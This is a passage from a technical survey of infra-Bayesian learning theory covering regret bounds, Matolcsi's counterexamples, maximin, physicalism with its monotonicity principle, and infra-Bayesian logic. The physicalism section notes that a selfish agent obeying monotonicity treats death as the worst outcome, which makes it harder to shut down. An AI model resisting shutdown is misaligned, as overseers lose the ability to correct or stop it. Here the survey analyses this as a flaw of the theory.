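Agnostic guarantees have a similar problem with large classes of policies. Kosoy and Pathak note that these guarantees can work for bandits when there are few policies, but regret grows as the square root of the number of policies. With a million policies, reducing the average regret to 0.1 would take on the order of 100 million rounds. For infinite classes, impossibility results are easy to prove.

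The infra-Bayesian standard is easier to meet because it requires less of the learner, but how much less depends on the hypotheses. An environment can satisfy several laws in the class at once, and the guarantee applies to each. If the environment satisfies one law that guarantees 0.4 per round and another that guarantees 0.6, the learner's average must approach at least 0.6. A learner can meet this lower standard and still behave badly in ways that the guarantee seems to rule out.

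### Learning quickly and computing quickly

The learner for finitely many arms is easy to run because it only keeps K averages. For most of the other results in this section, nobody has provided an efficient algorithm. The learner for communicating laws has to find the best policy for each law, and the learnability theorem does not bound how long that takes. Kosoy's thesis does not address computation, and its learner must repeatedly search a complicated set for the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed value. Kosoy's paper on ambiguous predictions gives two algorithms but no running times.

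Appel and Kosoy say that their method is not computationally efficient. Their prediction market can need little data but a huge amount of computation. For a class with 100 yes-or-no parameters, and so 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, the bound on the market's total error is only about 75 for δ = 0.01, but the market needs about 10³⁰ bettors and has to update all of them in every round.

Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in reinforcement learning when Murphy chooses the transitions. An efficient algorithm exists for a related game, but it requires the learner to see its opponent's moves, which is usually impossible here because Murphy is imaginary. Kosoy and Pathak have since found a polynomial-time learner for a special case of linear bandits.

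## Counterexamples to what the guarantees seem to promise

Even with unlimited data and computing power, a learner can have vanishing regret under every law in its class and still behave foolishly. David Matolcsi, a mathematician who studied infra-Bayesianism for three and a half months with Kosoy as mentor, worked through several examples in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023). In these examples, none of the learner's hypotheses fully describes the world, which is the situation the theory was meant to handle.

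Most of the counterexamples need only one simple game. In each round the agent either keeps a point or throws it away, then sees a bit, 0 or 1. The agent's choices don't affect the bits. A sensible agent would soon keep its point every time.

### A failure that low regret permits

A classical learner's hypotheses might be ordinary bandits, in which the chance of seeing a 1 depends only on the agent's action in that round. Suppose the learner throws away its point each round as long as the bits run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and keeps every point once a bit breaks the pattern. Under any bandit, the pattern has at most a 1/4 chance of lasting another two rounds, so the learner wastes little more than two points on average in total. Its regret per round therefore approaches 0 under every hypothesis, but it throws away every point in a world where the bits always alternate.

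The agent can still do badly if the world is slightly noisy. Matolcsi describes a more tolerant policy that throws the point away whenever the bits so far have nearly alternated. A long, nearly alternating sequence is still extremely unlikely under every bandit, so this policy also has low regret.

Adding more hypotheses would prevent some failures but not all. A two-state machine can produce alternating bits, so a learner whose class contains all communicating finite-state POMDPs can't fail on that sequence. But it can still fail on the sequence whose bit is 1 in every square-free position and 0 elsewhere, which begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. (A number is square-free if no perfect square above 1 divides it.) No finite-state machine is likely to produce this sequence for long, so a policy can score badly on it and still have low regret under every hypothesis in the class.

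Matolcsi concedes that these policies are contrived and that there is no obvious reason why training would produce one. The worry is that a pattern can occur naturally in the real world but be practically impossible under all of the agent's hypotheses. The regret bound then doesn't limit what the agent does when it sees the pattern.

Requiring the best policy for a prior, rather than just low regret, helps in one case, when the agent is certain that its actions don't affect the bits and gives every finite sequence of bits positive probability. The Bayes-optimal policy then never throws a point away, because keeping it would always raise the expected reward. This argument fails once the agent also considers hypotheses in which its actions affect the bits.

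### How much a partial law helps

In the infra-Bayesian version, the agent also earns 10 points whenever the bit is 0. (Dividing all the rewards by 11 would bring them back into the usual range.) Suppose first that each law only gives a range for the chance of a 1, and that this range does not depend on what the agent does.

The policy that fails on alternating bits still has low regret. If a law caps the chance of a 1 at 99% or less, Murphy can't keep the pattern going for more than about 200 rounds on average. If the law allows a higher chance, Murphy can lower the agent's score more by showing as many 1s as possible. The agent then gets little more than the point it keeps, whereas alternating bits would give it 5 points per round even while it throws its own point away.

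In a world that alternates, the only true law of this kind is the one that allows any probability from 0 to 1. It guarantees 1 point per round. The agent gets 5, so it has no regret, although it could have got 6.

The example depends on considering only laws that treat both actions alike. Under a law in which keeping the point ensures a 0, the agent could guarantee 11 points per round, but Murphy could use the alternating pattern to hold this policy to 5. A policy that occasionally kept its point to test for such laws could probably still have the same failure.

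On the square-free sequence, partial laws do better than complete hypotheses. About 61% of whole numbers are square-free (exactly 6/π²), so the 0s in the sequence are worth about 3.92 points per round. A law that says every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, and leaves the others open, fixes a third of the bits. Under this law, an agent that always keeps its point is guaranteed 3.33 + 1 = 4.33 points per round. An agent that threw its points away on the square-free sequence would get only 3.92. Since the law allows Murphy to produce that sequence, this agent would have a regret of at least 0.41 per round. A policy with low regret under the law therefore can't throw its points away on the square-free sequence.

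The law doesn't force the agent to behave perfectly, however. On the square-free sequence, an agent that keeps its point in only 41% of rounds already earns the guaranteed 4.33. Adding multiples of further squares raises this share, but the law needs a much longer repeating pattern:

| Positions where the bit must be 0 | Length of the pattern | Guarantee per round | Share of points the agent must keep |
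|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | 4 | 3.50 | 0% |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 36 | 4.33 | 41% |
| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 900 | 4.60 | 68% |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 44,100 | 4.73 | 81% |

According to Matolcsi, the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that some class of laws is small enough to fit inside the agent and still close enough to every world the agent is likely to meet. Nobody knows whether such a class exists, and Matolcsi doubts that anyone can say precisely which worlds an agent is "likely to meet".

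Matolcsi's shorter *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* turns the example into a prediction task in which the agent earns a point for each correct guess. A classical learner may get every bit of the square-free sequence wrong. If an infra-Bayesian learner's class includes the law that every fourth bit is 0, the learner is guaranteed to get at least about a quarter of the bits right in the long run, but these need not include any of the fourth bits. An agent that always guesses 1 misses every fourth bit and still gets 61% right, well above the guarantee. More laws of the same kind would not prevent this, because even a law that fixed every 0 in the sequence would guarantee only 39%.

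Matolcsi found this only moderately satisfying and would have preferred a proof that the agent learns the fourth bits. Kosoy replied that an agent's particular actions matter only as a means to doing well overall, and that an agent could have a good reason to guess a fourth bit wrong, since this might make other bits easier to guess. In this world, though, it doesn't. An agent that guessed 0 on every fourth bit and 1 on the rest would get 86% right, so the agent that always guesses 1 also does much worse overall.

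### False messages

An agent that follows the best policy for its prior can also go wrong. Suppose the bits repeatedly spell out, in Morse code, that the agent's actions have made no difference so far, but that a thousand 0s will follow if it throws its points away until round 1,000. The agent complies, but the 0s don't come. The bits then spell out an apology and a similar promise for round 10,000, and so on.

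Whether a Bayesian agent keeps falling for this depends on its prior. In Matolcsi's example, the prior gives substantial weight to hypotheses in which such messages are true, one for each deadline, and almost none to any other hypothesis in which the bits would form messages. Each new message is then strong evidence that the latest promise is true. Suppose the agent gives it a probability of 1/2 and expects each point thrown away in round t to bring 10 points around round 10t. With a discount factor of γ, throwing the point away is worth it as long as

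5 × γ^(9t) > 1,

which holds until t is about 0.18/(1 − γ). The agent's effective lifetime is 1/(1 − γ) rounds, so it wastes its points for about the first 18% of its life. In a lifetime of a million rounds, that is about 180,000 points. A longer lifetime doesn't reduce the share.

None of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap, because each promise concerns a limited number of rounds. So the class can be learnable, and the agent can have low regret under every hypothesis in it. The failure occurs because the world that sends false messages isn't in the class.

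An infra-Bayes-optimal agent, which follows the best policy for a prior over laws, can make the same mistake. Suppose its prior favours laws that force Murphy to send the messages and keep the promises, and that no other law with much weight requires messages. A Murphy free to spell out messages could have shown only 1s instead, which would have been worse for the agent. So when the agent sees messages, it concludes that Murphy must be bound by one of the laws in which the promises are true, and it gives up its points.

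A more natural prior might prevent this in both theories. The Solomonoff prior gives more weight to computable sequences that shorter programs can produce. Matolcsi cites a 2011 theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which implies that a predictor with a normalised version of this prior learns that every even bit is 0, whatever the odd bits are. So an idealised Bayesian can handle Kosoy's standard illustration without partial hypotheses. But the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, and Matolcsi thinks such a simple regularity should not need a hard theorem. When Matolcsi wrote, nobody knew whether the predictor would also learn that the even bits are 0 with probability 80%, or what would happen with agents whose actions might matter.

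### More good luck than any law allows

Infra-Bayesianism was supposed to capture how people can learn that a hot stove burns without understanding the rest of the world. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned only that the stove always burns its hand. On a rainy day, everything it can't explain is bad, as it expects from Murphy. When the rain stops, it suspects a trick to make it touch the stove. Then it finds a coin. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to it than an unburnt hand, so a trick would make no sense. None of its laws explains such luck, so it has no reason to avoid touching the stove.

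The arithmetic is the same as for the alternating bits. If leaving the stove alone is worth 1 point per round and the rest of the world may be as bad as possible, the guarantee is 1 point per round. If the rest of the world happens to supply 5 points per round, the agent can touch the stove every round and still have no regret. Matolcsi admits that the story is somewhat unfair, because an agent with a law that explains most of the good luck would still have to avoid the stove.

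Kosoy objected that the agent would touch the stove to explore, not to celebrate. Kosoy argued that any learner has to test hypotheses in which a seemingly bad action is sometimes good, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that this agent had finished exploring and had seen the stove burn its hand many times. Matolcsi found it strange that good weather could remove the guarantee that the agent would stay away.

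Kosoy then agreed that a regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm wouldn't do it. Such an algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the observations and follows the best policy for that hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if doing so were worthwhile under some plausible hypothesis.

Kosoy also looked for a stronger requirement that would rule out this behaviour. A policy is "robustly optimal" for a law if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when a little noise is added to the law. Without the noise, Murphy might never produce the situations in which a policy behaves foolishly. Kosoy proposed that a learner should converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true law, but soon withdrew the proposal because two laws, one more detailed than the other, can both be true of the same world, and there may be no policy that is optimal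 for both.

Kosoy's example has two observations, p and q, and two actions, a and b. Seeing p is worth 1 point more than seeing q, and taking a is worth 0.1 more than taking b. Under the law that anything may happen, the only robustly optimal policy is always to take a. But under a more detailed law in which b makes p more likely, it can be right to take b after seeing p. Kosoy considered adding a law that the world ignores the agent's actions, which would make b pointless. Adding it would probably require letting the agent randomise in a way that Murphy can't observe, and the theory could then lose its treatment of Newcomb-like problems.

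Kosoy tentatively concluded that the agent may have to touch the stove sometimes. With a rich enough prior, there is always some way touching it might improve the rest of the world, so the agent never finishes learning that it shouldn't. This explains the behaviour, but accepting it means giving up the simple lesson the stove was meant to illustrate.

### Why a law about averages does not repair this

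The best repair Matolcsi had heard of was to add laws of the form "the stove always burns, and the rest of the world gives at least c points per round on average", for many values of c. One of these laws would account for most of the agent's good luck, so the agent could no longer touch the stove and still meet its guarantee.

It is hard to specify what period the average covers. A law could require, for example, at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds. But if good and bad luck come in longer and longer runs, as in the coin flips with doubling runs, some stretch of 100 rounds will eventually be all bad. The same is true of any fixed period, so every such law is false, however good the overall average is.

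A law about the average over the infinite future doesn't work either. It allows any finite run of bad luck, so Murphy can always put off the good luck. Credal sets must be closed, and in the topology that Appel and Kosoy use, the closure of such a law contains every distribution, so the law rules nothing out.

That leaves the average over the agent's own lifetime, weighted by its discount factor γ. But learnability requires that regret under each fixed law vanish as γ approaches 1, and a law defined by this average would change with γ. Matolcsi gives the example of a law under which the stove burns the agent 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. To test it, the agent would have to spend half its life burning its hand, which would be a waste if the law is false. But an agent that never tries misses a fortune if the law is true. If the number of burns were fixed, at 10,000 for example,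 the test would take up a negligible part of a long enough life. Matolcsi saw no other way to define the average.

### Is maximin too pessimistic?

Many readers object, more basically, that nobody should plan for the worst case. In the worst case a person has a stroke in the next few seconds, and no sensible person chooses a career on that basis. And if a meteor might strike whatever the agent does, every option has the same catastrophic worst case, so maximin can't rank them.

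Kosoy replies that the agent uses maximin only within each law and has a prior over many laws. One of these laws can put an upper bound on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that law and plan accordingly. In Kosoy's view, the agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

In the meteor example, suppose the agent gives 95% weight to the law in which arms A and B guarantee 0.3 and 0.4, and 5% to the law that anything may happen. The second law guarantees 0 for both arms, so the mixture rule gives 0.285 for A and 0.38 for B, and the agent still picks B. If it instead pooled the two laws into one credal set, both arms would guarantee 0 and it would have no preference. A catastrophic law can still affect choices when some action keeps its value in the catastrophe. For example, an agent with a 5% weight on doom might call its parents more often, but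 only if doing so loses little value in the other 95%.

The prior also makes the agent less cautious about things it can partly predict. If the agent suspects that the odd bits are slightly more often 1 than 0, it can include a law with that bias as well as the law that leaves them unconstrained. The best policy is then probably to bet on the odd bits occasionally and stop if the bets keep losing.

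Kosoy defends maximin on the grounds that it gives a guarantee whichever law in a learnable class is true. Assuming the best case instead gives no comparable guarantee. Kosoy has also mentioned an unpublished theorem that almost any guarantee a designer might want can be written as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis.

This answers the stroke and meteor examples, provided the class contains a suitable law. Matolcsi's cases show that some of what remains can be known. The square-free sequence is perfectly predictable, and a short program can produce it. The agent is pessimistic about part of it only because no finite-state law captures the whole pattern. Likewise, the good weather in the stove example may be easy to explain with a law that the agent lacks. So the agent assumes the worst about whatever its class can't express, which may include much that another agent could learn.

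The cases also show a different problem with pessimism. The agent by the stove can be careless, rather than too cautious, because its guarantee is so low that careless actions still meet it. In the example of the false messages, the prior over laws, which is supposed to limit the pessimism, misleads the agent.

### Matolcsi's wider review and Kosoy's answers

Matolcsi's broader review, published on LessWrong on 28 February 2023, was mostly critical. It compared infra-Bayesianism with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected reward using the Solomonoff prior. Matolcsi found many definitions and conjectures but very few useful properties proved for infra-Bayesian agents and not for AIXI. Matolcsi thought the theory did well on Newcomb-like problems and was an improvement for worlds outside the agent's hypothesis class, but couldn't say how large an improvement. The theory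 did not address traps or the enormous data and computation that a very general prior requires, and its results on games between infra-Bayesian agents were preliminary.

Matolcsi also doubted that a theory of ideal agents would help with real ones. The example was Napoleon, who had goals and changed plans in response to evidence. A British general would have gained little from knowing whether Napoleon was closer to a Bayesian or an infra-Bayesian. Matolcsi expected the first dangerous AI systems to be similar collections of rough heuristics, and advised newcomers to try their own approach before studying the existing one. The review's most serious objection was to the monotonicity principle, which affects the theory's extension to agents inside the world.

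Matolcsi did not blame Kosoy for the lack of results, since only two people had done most of the work on a hard problem. Matolcsi later distinguished "internal" results, which develop a theory's own tools, from "external" ones, which answer questions people already had. Complex analysis is valued partly because it helped prove the prime number theorem, and Matolcsi saw little of this kind in infra-Bayesianism apart from the work on Newcomb's problem. Kosoy thought the distinction was less clear. In Kosoy's view, if the goal is a mathematical theory of agents, theorems about learning are part of the answer, and a strong enough regret bound would be evidence that an algorithm was close to general intelligence. Kosoy was comfortable with a research programme that produced only internal results for a long time.

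Kosoy was optimistic that a prior could be both rich and tractable. In Kosoy's view, a version of the Solomonoff prior with limits on computation almost works, and fails only because P ≠ NP or, more precisely, because some problems seem to be hard even on average. Kosoy also pointed to deep learning, in which simple algorithms do well across many fields, and suspected that a prior of the right kind explains this. The success of deep learning suggests that some tractable method generalises broadly, but it doesn't show that the method amounts to a prior over laws or has the guarantees Kosoy wants.

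### What the later regret theorems change

The regret theorems of 2024 and 2025 partly answer the complaint about missing results, because they show how quickly a learner can reach its guarantee. Matolcsi expected that exact rates would not affect the counterexamples, and mostly they don't. A regret bound compares the learner with V\*, and the foolish infra-Bayesian agents in these examples already earn more than V\* under every true law in their class. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 method for reinforcement learning relies on ignoring whatever the guarantee doesn't require, which makes learning easier but gives the agent no reason to take advantage of an environment that is kinder than the worst case.

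The algorithms behind the bounds are more helpful. The learner in Kosoy's 2024 thesis works much like the natural algorithm in Kosoy's defence, so it doesn't fail arbitrarily on one particular sequence. But it keeps following a false law as long as the outcomes it observes are compatible with that law. Suppose the class contains a law in which touching the stove brings good weather, but no law in which leaving the stove alone does the same. If the weather stays good, the learner will keep touching the stove and burning its hand.

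Kosoy's 2025 work on ambiguous predictions comes closest to what Matolcsi wanted for the fourth bits, because it counts vague predictions as mistakes. If the true hypothesis is that every fourth bit is 0, the learner has to predict exactly 0 on those bits, and with a finite hypothesis class it can fail only a limited number of times. Success on the other bits can't make up for these mistakes. This result covers only prediction, where the learner's answers don't affect what happens next. A designer can't simply impose the same rule on an agent that acts, because a wrong guess on one bit might make the others easier to guess.

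## Unfinished constructions: agents inside the world and a logic of beliefs

All the agents so far are modeled as separate from the worlds they act on. A real robot is made of the same matter as its surroundings, and no theory of physics is stated in terms of what its camera will show.

The agent therefore needs what Kosoy calls bridge rules, which translate physical quantities into the agent's observations and its actions back into physical quantities. In a second interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explained that these rules are a problem for an agent that prefers simple hypotheses, because the laws of physics may be short but the rule that turns quantum fields into pixels is extremely complex.

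Throwing a towel over the camera turns every pixel black, which is a very simple event for an agent that describes the world by its pixels. For that agent, the hypothesis that the constants of physics change whenever this happens is hardly more complicated than ordinary physics, though any physicist would dismiss it. The agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour a theory, such as evolution, for explaining how the agent came to exist.

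*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) removes the boundary between agent and world. The agent's hypotheses describe the universe without singling out the agent. The agent knows its own source code, so it works out whether a given universe runs that code and on which inputs. It should expect to observe those inputs. This requires a mathematical definition of which programs a physical universe runs.

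### Joint beliefs about physics and programs

A computational universe is an assignment of an output to each program on a finite list, which includes the agent's own program applied to each possible history. Only one assignment is correct, but the agent doesn't know which one because it hasn't run all the programs.

A physicalist hypothesis has a set of possible physical states and a joint belief about the computational universe and the physical state. The belief is a supracontribution, which Gelb also used for Newcomb's problem. This is a set of measures whose total probability may be less than one, and here it must contain at least one ordinary distribution, whose total is exactly one. One hypothesis may describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of tables and chairs.

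The bridge transform adds a third item to this belief, a set α of computational universes that are physically indistinguishable from the correct one. A program is running if it has the same output in every member of α. Every program is therefore running if α contains only the correct universe, and none is if α contains all computational universes.

A contribution over these triples belongs to the transform if it meets two conditions. The first is that the correct universe always lies in α. The second must hold for every rule for rewriting the outputs. After we apply the rule, discard the probability wherever the rewritten universe is not in α, and then remove α from the triples, the original hypothesis must allow whatever is left. The idea is that if physics doesn't depend on a program's output, changing the output should not produce anything the agent had ruled out.

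### One program and one lamp

Take a universe that contains only a lamp, and a single program that outputs 0 or 1. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output, but believes that the lamp is lit with probability 0.2 if the output is 0 and 0.7 if the output is 1.

When the program is not running, α contains both outputs, so the rule "set the output to 0" moves all the probability of this case to output 0. Under the hypothesis, a lit lamp has probability at most 0.2 with output 0. The rule "set the output to 1" gives a limit of 0.7. Both limits must hold, so the probability that the lamp is lit and the program is not running is at most 0.2. For a dark lamp the limits are 0.8 and 0.3, so the corresponding probability is at most 0.3. The program therefore fails to run with probability at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

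This is the overlap between the two distributions over the lamp. Kosoy and Appel proved that the same holds for any program with two outputs and any finite set of physical states. If the lamp always shows the output, the distributions don't overlap and the program is certainly running, but if the lamp doesn't depend on the output, they overlap completely and the program may not be running.

The example also shows why the agent needs Knightian uncertainty. Suppose it gave each output a probability of exactly 1/2. If there were any probability that the output was 1 and the program was not running, the rule "set the output to 0" would raise the probability of output 0 above 1/2, contradicting the agent's belief. The same argument applies to output 0, so the program would always count as running, even if nothing in the universe depended on it. Kosoy gives this as one reason why the theory has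 no ordinary Bayesian version.

### Why no computation can count as bad

The lamp calculation limits the probability that the program is *not* running, but nothing limits the probability that it is. Kosoy and Appel proved that if the transform allows some set α, it also allows every smaller set that still contains the correct universe, and so allows for more programs to be running. They wanted this property because a closer look at the world might always reveal small features that depend on further computations.

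It has an unwelcome effect on the agent's values. Suppose the program simulates a person in pain, and the loss is 0.8 if it runs and 0.3 if it doesn't. The agent can build a lamp that shows the program's output or one that ignores it. With the first lamp, the program runs and the loss is 0.8. With the second, Murphy can still have the program run somewhere out of sight, so the worst-case loss is again 0.8 and the agent has no reason to avoid running the program.

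Now suppose the program simulates a happy person, and the loss is 0.1 if the program runs and 0.3 if it doesn't. The first lamp gives a loss of 0.1. With the second, Murphy leaves the program out and the loss is 0.3, so the agent builds the first lamp.

In general, the agent acts as if the loss for each α were the highest loss for any subset of α. This adjusted loss never rises when more programs run. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle, and it means the agent must act as if no running computation had negative value.

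The destruction of everything that matters is therefore always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world never makes things worse. For a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel noted that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down.

People can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle and humans aren't perfect physicalists. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, or that one should accept the consequences. They argued that an AI with this flaw might still do nearly what its user wanted, since it would go wrong mainly when every alternative to total destruction was even worse. The exception they mentioned was an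 AI seeking a compromise between several users. It might give each a separate world, and Alice's world might contain atrocities against a copy of Bob. Matolcsi strongly opposed accepting the principle on such grounds.

### Does the principle follow without physicalism?

In April 2023 Matolcsi argued that it does, given two assumptions. The first is that the badness of n exact copies of some suffering grows more slowly than n. For example, a computer that runs a simulation of suffering twice to check for errors doesn't seem to do twice the harm. The second is that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it expects the insides of quarks to be full of tiny copies of every kind of suffering and to contain nothing good.

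Matolcsi's agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. Suppose that the harm of n copies of this torture is proportional to √n and that the agent assumes there are a trillion hidden copies. One more copy then adds only about 0.0000005 times the harm of the first. Even if the first copy would be a million times as bad as the ice cream is good, the added harm is only half as large as the benefit of the ice cream, so the agent accepts the trade.

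If harm adds up, the trillionth copy is as bad as the first and the argument fails. Matolcsi accepted this, but pointed out that physicalism would need reworking. It relies on an extreme form of the first assumption, in which running the same computation twice is no different from running it once.

The second assumption is harder to defend outside physicalism. Kosoy replied that the conclusion requires hypotheses that allow anything to be simulated somewhere. An agent with a prior over laws can also have other hypotheses. Suppose it gives 90% weight to the law that anything may be hidden and 10% to a law with no hidden copies. The mixture rule then counts at least a tenth of the full harm, which is worth 100,000 ice creams, and the agent refuses. It could never learn which law is true, because the copies are hidden, so its behaviour always depends on its prior. An agent whose reward depends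 only on its observations, as in the regret theorems, doesn't face this problem.

Matolcsi's argument shows that the principle can arise outside physicalism, but only for an agent that cares about things it can't observe and gives almost no weight to laws that limit them. In the 2021 version of physicalism, the agent has no such laws, because the transform of every hypothesis allows hidden computations.

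### The 2025 repair and its cost

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents a second bridge transform, whose mathematics is by Kosoy. Ogren calls the original transform liberal and the new one conservative. The conservative transform starts from the liberal one and keeps only the possibilities in which α is as large as it can be, so that no program runs unless the hypothesis requires it. A further step restores the closure conditions that a belief must meet.

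With this transform, the agent avoids simulating the person in pain. The lamp that shows the output still gives a loss of 0.8, but the lamp that ignores it now gives 0.3. The transform also lets a selfish agent take all its copies into account, whereas the loss function in the 2021 paper depended only on the best-off copy.

The cost appears when the agent learns something about mathematics. The table compares the two transforms for the one-program universe.

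| What the agent believes | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Output unknown, lamp shows it | Program runs | Program runs |
| Output unknown, lamp ignores it | Program may or may not run | Program does not run |
| Output is 1, lamp ignores it | Program runs | Program runs |

The last row is a more specific version of the one above it, because the only change is that the agent has learned the output. In both transforms, an agent can't be certain of an output unless the program runs somewhere, so the program now counts as running. The liberal transform already allowed for this possibility, but the conservative one did not, so if the program simulates a person in pain, the guaranteed loss rises from 0.3 to 0.8 even though the lamp is the same. Elsewhere in infra-Bayesianism, narrowing a belief never makes the guarantee worse.

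Kosoy and Appel considered this kind of workaround in 2021 and expected it to "spoil ability to learn in some way", but nobody has proved that it does. Ogren, who gives the counterexample in a footnote, treats the monotonicity problem as resolved. That is fair as far as the definitions go, since they no longer impose the principle on the agent. But the new transform replaces one extreme assumption with another, because an agent that knows nothing about either programs or physics now concludes that the two are completely unconnected.

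### Physicalism still lacks a theory of learning

Most of the results Kosoy and Appel proved in 2021 concern the liberal transform itself. Forgetting α gives back the original hypothesis. A more specific hypothesis, or a more detailed description of the physical state, gives a result at least as specific. The transform is continuous if all the sets involved are finite.

They also checked the theory against ordinary agents. Any law for an environment that responds only to the agent's actions has a physicalist translation, and every policy has the same expected loss under the law and its translation. This still holds if the agent has a computer, provided the computer's other programs aren't entangled with the agent's own.

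The match does not hold for Newcomb-like problems. In counterfactual mugging, Omega may predict the agent by running its code on the branch where the coin lands heads. A selfish physicalist agent counts that simulation as one of its own experiences, so a branch that never happened can affect its loss. Kosoy and Appel expected that agents with other values could avoid this, but left the question for later work.

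Even the definition of following a policy is tentative. The agent is responsible for its action after a history only if the universe actually ran its program at every earlier step of that history. Otherwise it would also be responsible for the actions of copies with false memories, and an agent can't learn if it can't trust its memory. When Kosoy and Appel published the definition, they had only one result supporting it.

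Ogren proves that the conservative transform always gives a belief of the required kind and can give every such belief, and that mixtures and intersections of these beliefs are also of that kind. Neither version has a regret bound, and Ogren calls this the biggest gap in the theory. There is also no short list of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies, so other definitions may turn out to be better. A 2024 application to quantum mechanics rests partly on proofs that use monotonicity, and these proofs may not hold after the repair.

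Kosoy has outlined a definition of learning for physicalist agents. Because of traps, it doesn't require the agent to learn about the physical universe in general. Instead, the agent learns about mathematics by running computations that it can assume have no side effects, and relies on its prior for physics. A regret bound for such agents matters because *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) builds a hypothetical alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation, on physicalism. The method is supposed to let an AI system learn its user's values and act on them reliably, but proving that it would requires a regret bound.

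The question of how to compute the transform efficiently is even further from being answered. Five yes-or-no programs give 32 computational universes and about 4.3 billion sets of them, and six programs give about 18 quintillion sets. A program that computed the transform directly from its definition would therefore be useless beyond toy cases. Kosoy and Appel left the transform's computational complexity for future study.

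### A logic for writing laws

The second construction addresses the more practical problem of how to write a law down. A world with twenty yes-or-no features has about a million states, so a table of its transitions needs at least a million rows for each action. A logical sentence such as "opening the door changes nothing except the door" covers all the rows for that action in one line.

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023) develops a language in which such sentences describe infra-Bayesian hypotheses. In Kosoy's original sketch, each formula stands for a supracontribution. "And" is the intersection of two such sets, and "or" is the smallest closed convex set containing both. The propositional version has no "not", which makes sense because what lies outside a convex set is usually not convex. With symbols for the initial state and the effect of each action, a list of axioms defines a partially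 observable decision process in which Murphy chooses the transitions. An agent could then give shorter lists a higher prior probability, as the Solomonoff prior does with shorter programs.

This logic of beliefs seems to have no good Bayesian counterpart. Two complete probabilistic descriptions of the world are either identical or incompatible, so joining them with "and" never produces anything useful. Partial descriptions can be compatible while each contains information the other lacks. For example, "every fourth bit is 0" and "every ninth bit is 0" together make a stronger law than either alone.

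The first-order version, in which variables range over the elements of finite sets, works and is expressive enough for many applications. The higher-order version also has predicates about other predicates, and nobody has found a consistent interpretation for it.

### Where continuity and composition conflict

The logic can allow predicates about predicates only if the supracontributions on a space form a space of the same kind. Every operation in the logic must be a permitted map between such spaces, and composing two permitted maps must give another permitted map. Kosoy's sketch used compact spaces, such as an interval or the set of infinite bit strings, and permitted all continuous maps, which meet the composition requirement. But Kosoy later noted that "and" and "for all" are discontinuous except on finite sets.

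The finite case works because supracontributions allow probabilities to sum to less than 1. Suppose one hypothesis gives a coin a probability of heads of exactly 1/2, and another gives it exactly 1/2 + 1/n. Represented as credal sets, the two hypotheses contradict each other for every n, then suddenly agree in the limit. Represented as supracontributions, they overlap, because both allow 1/2 for heads and 1/2 − 1/n for tails. Only 1/n of the probability is missing, and this amount shrinks smoothly to zero as n grows.

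This no longer helps on an interval. "The number is exactly 0" and "the number is exactly 1/n" share only the contribution that is zero everywhere, so their conjunction is a complete contradiction for every n. In the limit, however, the two statements are the same and there is no contradiction.

The obvious fixes conflict with other requirements. One could permit only maps that never cause such jumps when a predicate is pulled back along them. These are roughly the open maps, which send open sets to open sets. But a sentence that mentions the same variable twice needs the map from x to (x, x), which sends an interval to a diagonal line in a square, and that line is not open. One could also use a one-sided notion of continuity that allows the jump, like the one in Appel's domain theory. But the equality symbol in Kosoy's sketch requires any two distinct points to have disjoint neighbourhoods,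 and under the one-sided notion a predicate and a stronger one do not.

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* examines several candidate interpretations and finds that each fails. It leaves open whether the obstacles are mostly technical or reflect a deeper problem. The examples above suggest that at least one obstacle is more than technical, because any interpretation has to give up a familiar feature of logic or a familiar notion of space.

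Even a successful interpretation might not be usable by a machine. Kosoy's best guess for the higher-order logic is that a program could eventually detect when a conclusion does not follow from some axioms, but might run forever when it does follow. For a much narrower propositional logic, in which each hypothesis is defined by linear equations, Kosoy conjectured that a program can check whether a list of axioms is consistent in polynomial time. The corresponding problem in classical logic is NP-hard. Kosoy gave a candidate algorithm for a related problem about vector spaces, but only part of a proof that it is correct.

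In May 2026, LessWrong's index of infra-Bayesianism posts listed nothing new on the logic since July 2023 and nothing on physicalism since Ogren's post. Researchers outside the framework have meanwhile made progress on composing partial descriptions. *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024) tracks the separate sources of uncertainty and proves that combining steps this way gives tighter bounds than the standard theory of convex sets.

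Liell-Cock and Staton's language for credal sets takes the same approach and already runs. In one of their examples, a robot's attempt to move forward succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so two successes in a row have a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. A programmer can also use the language to search for the worst expected score by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the unknown probabilities. Programmers can therefore write and evaluate some partial models. But these models are programs that generate outcomes one step after another, whereas the logic was meant to let someone state separate facts about the world and have the law follow from all of them together.

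## An algorithm proved to run in polynomial time

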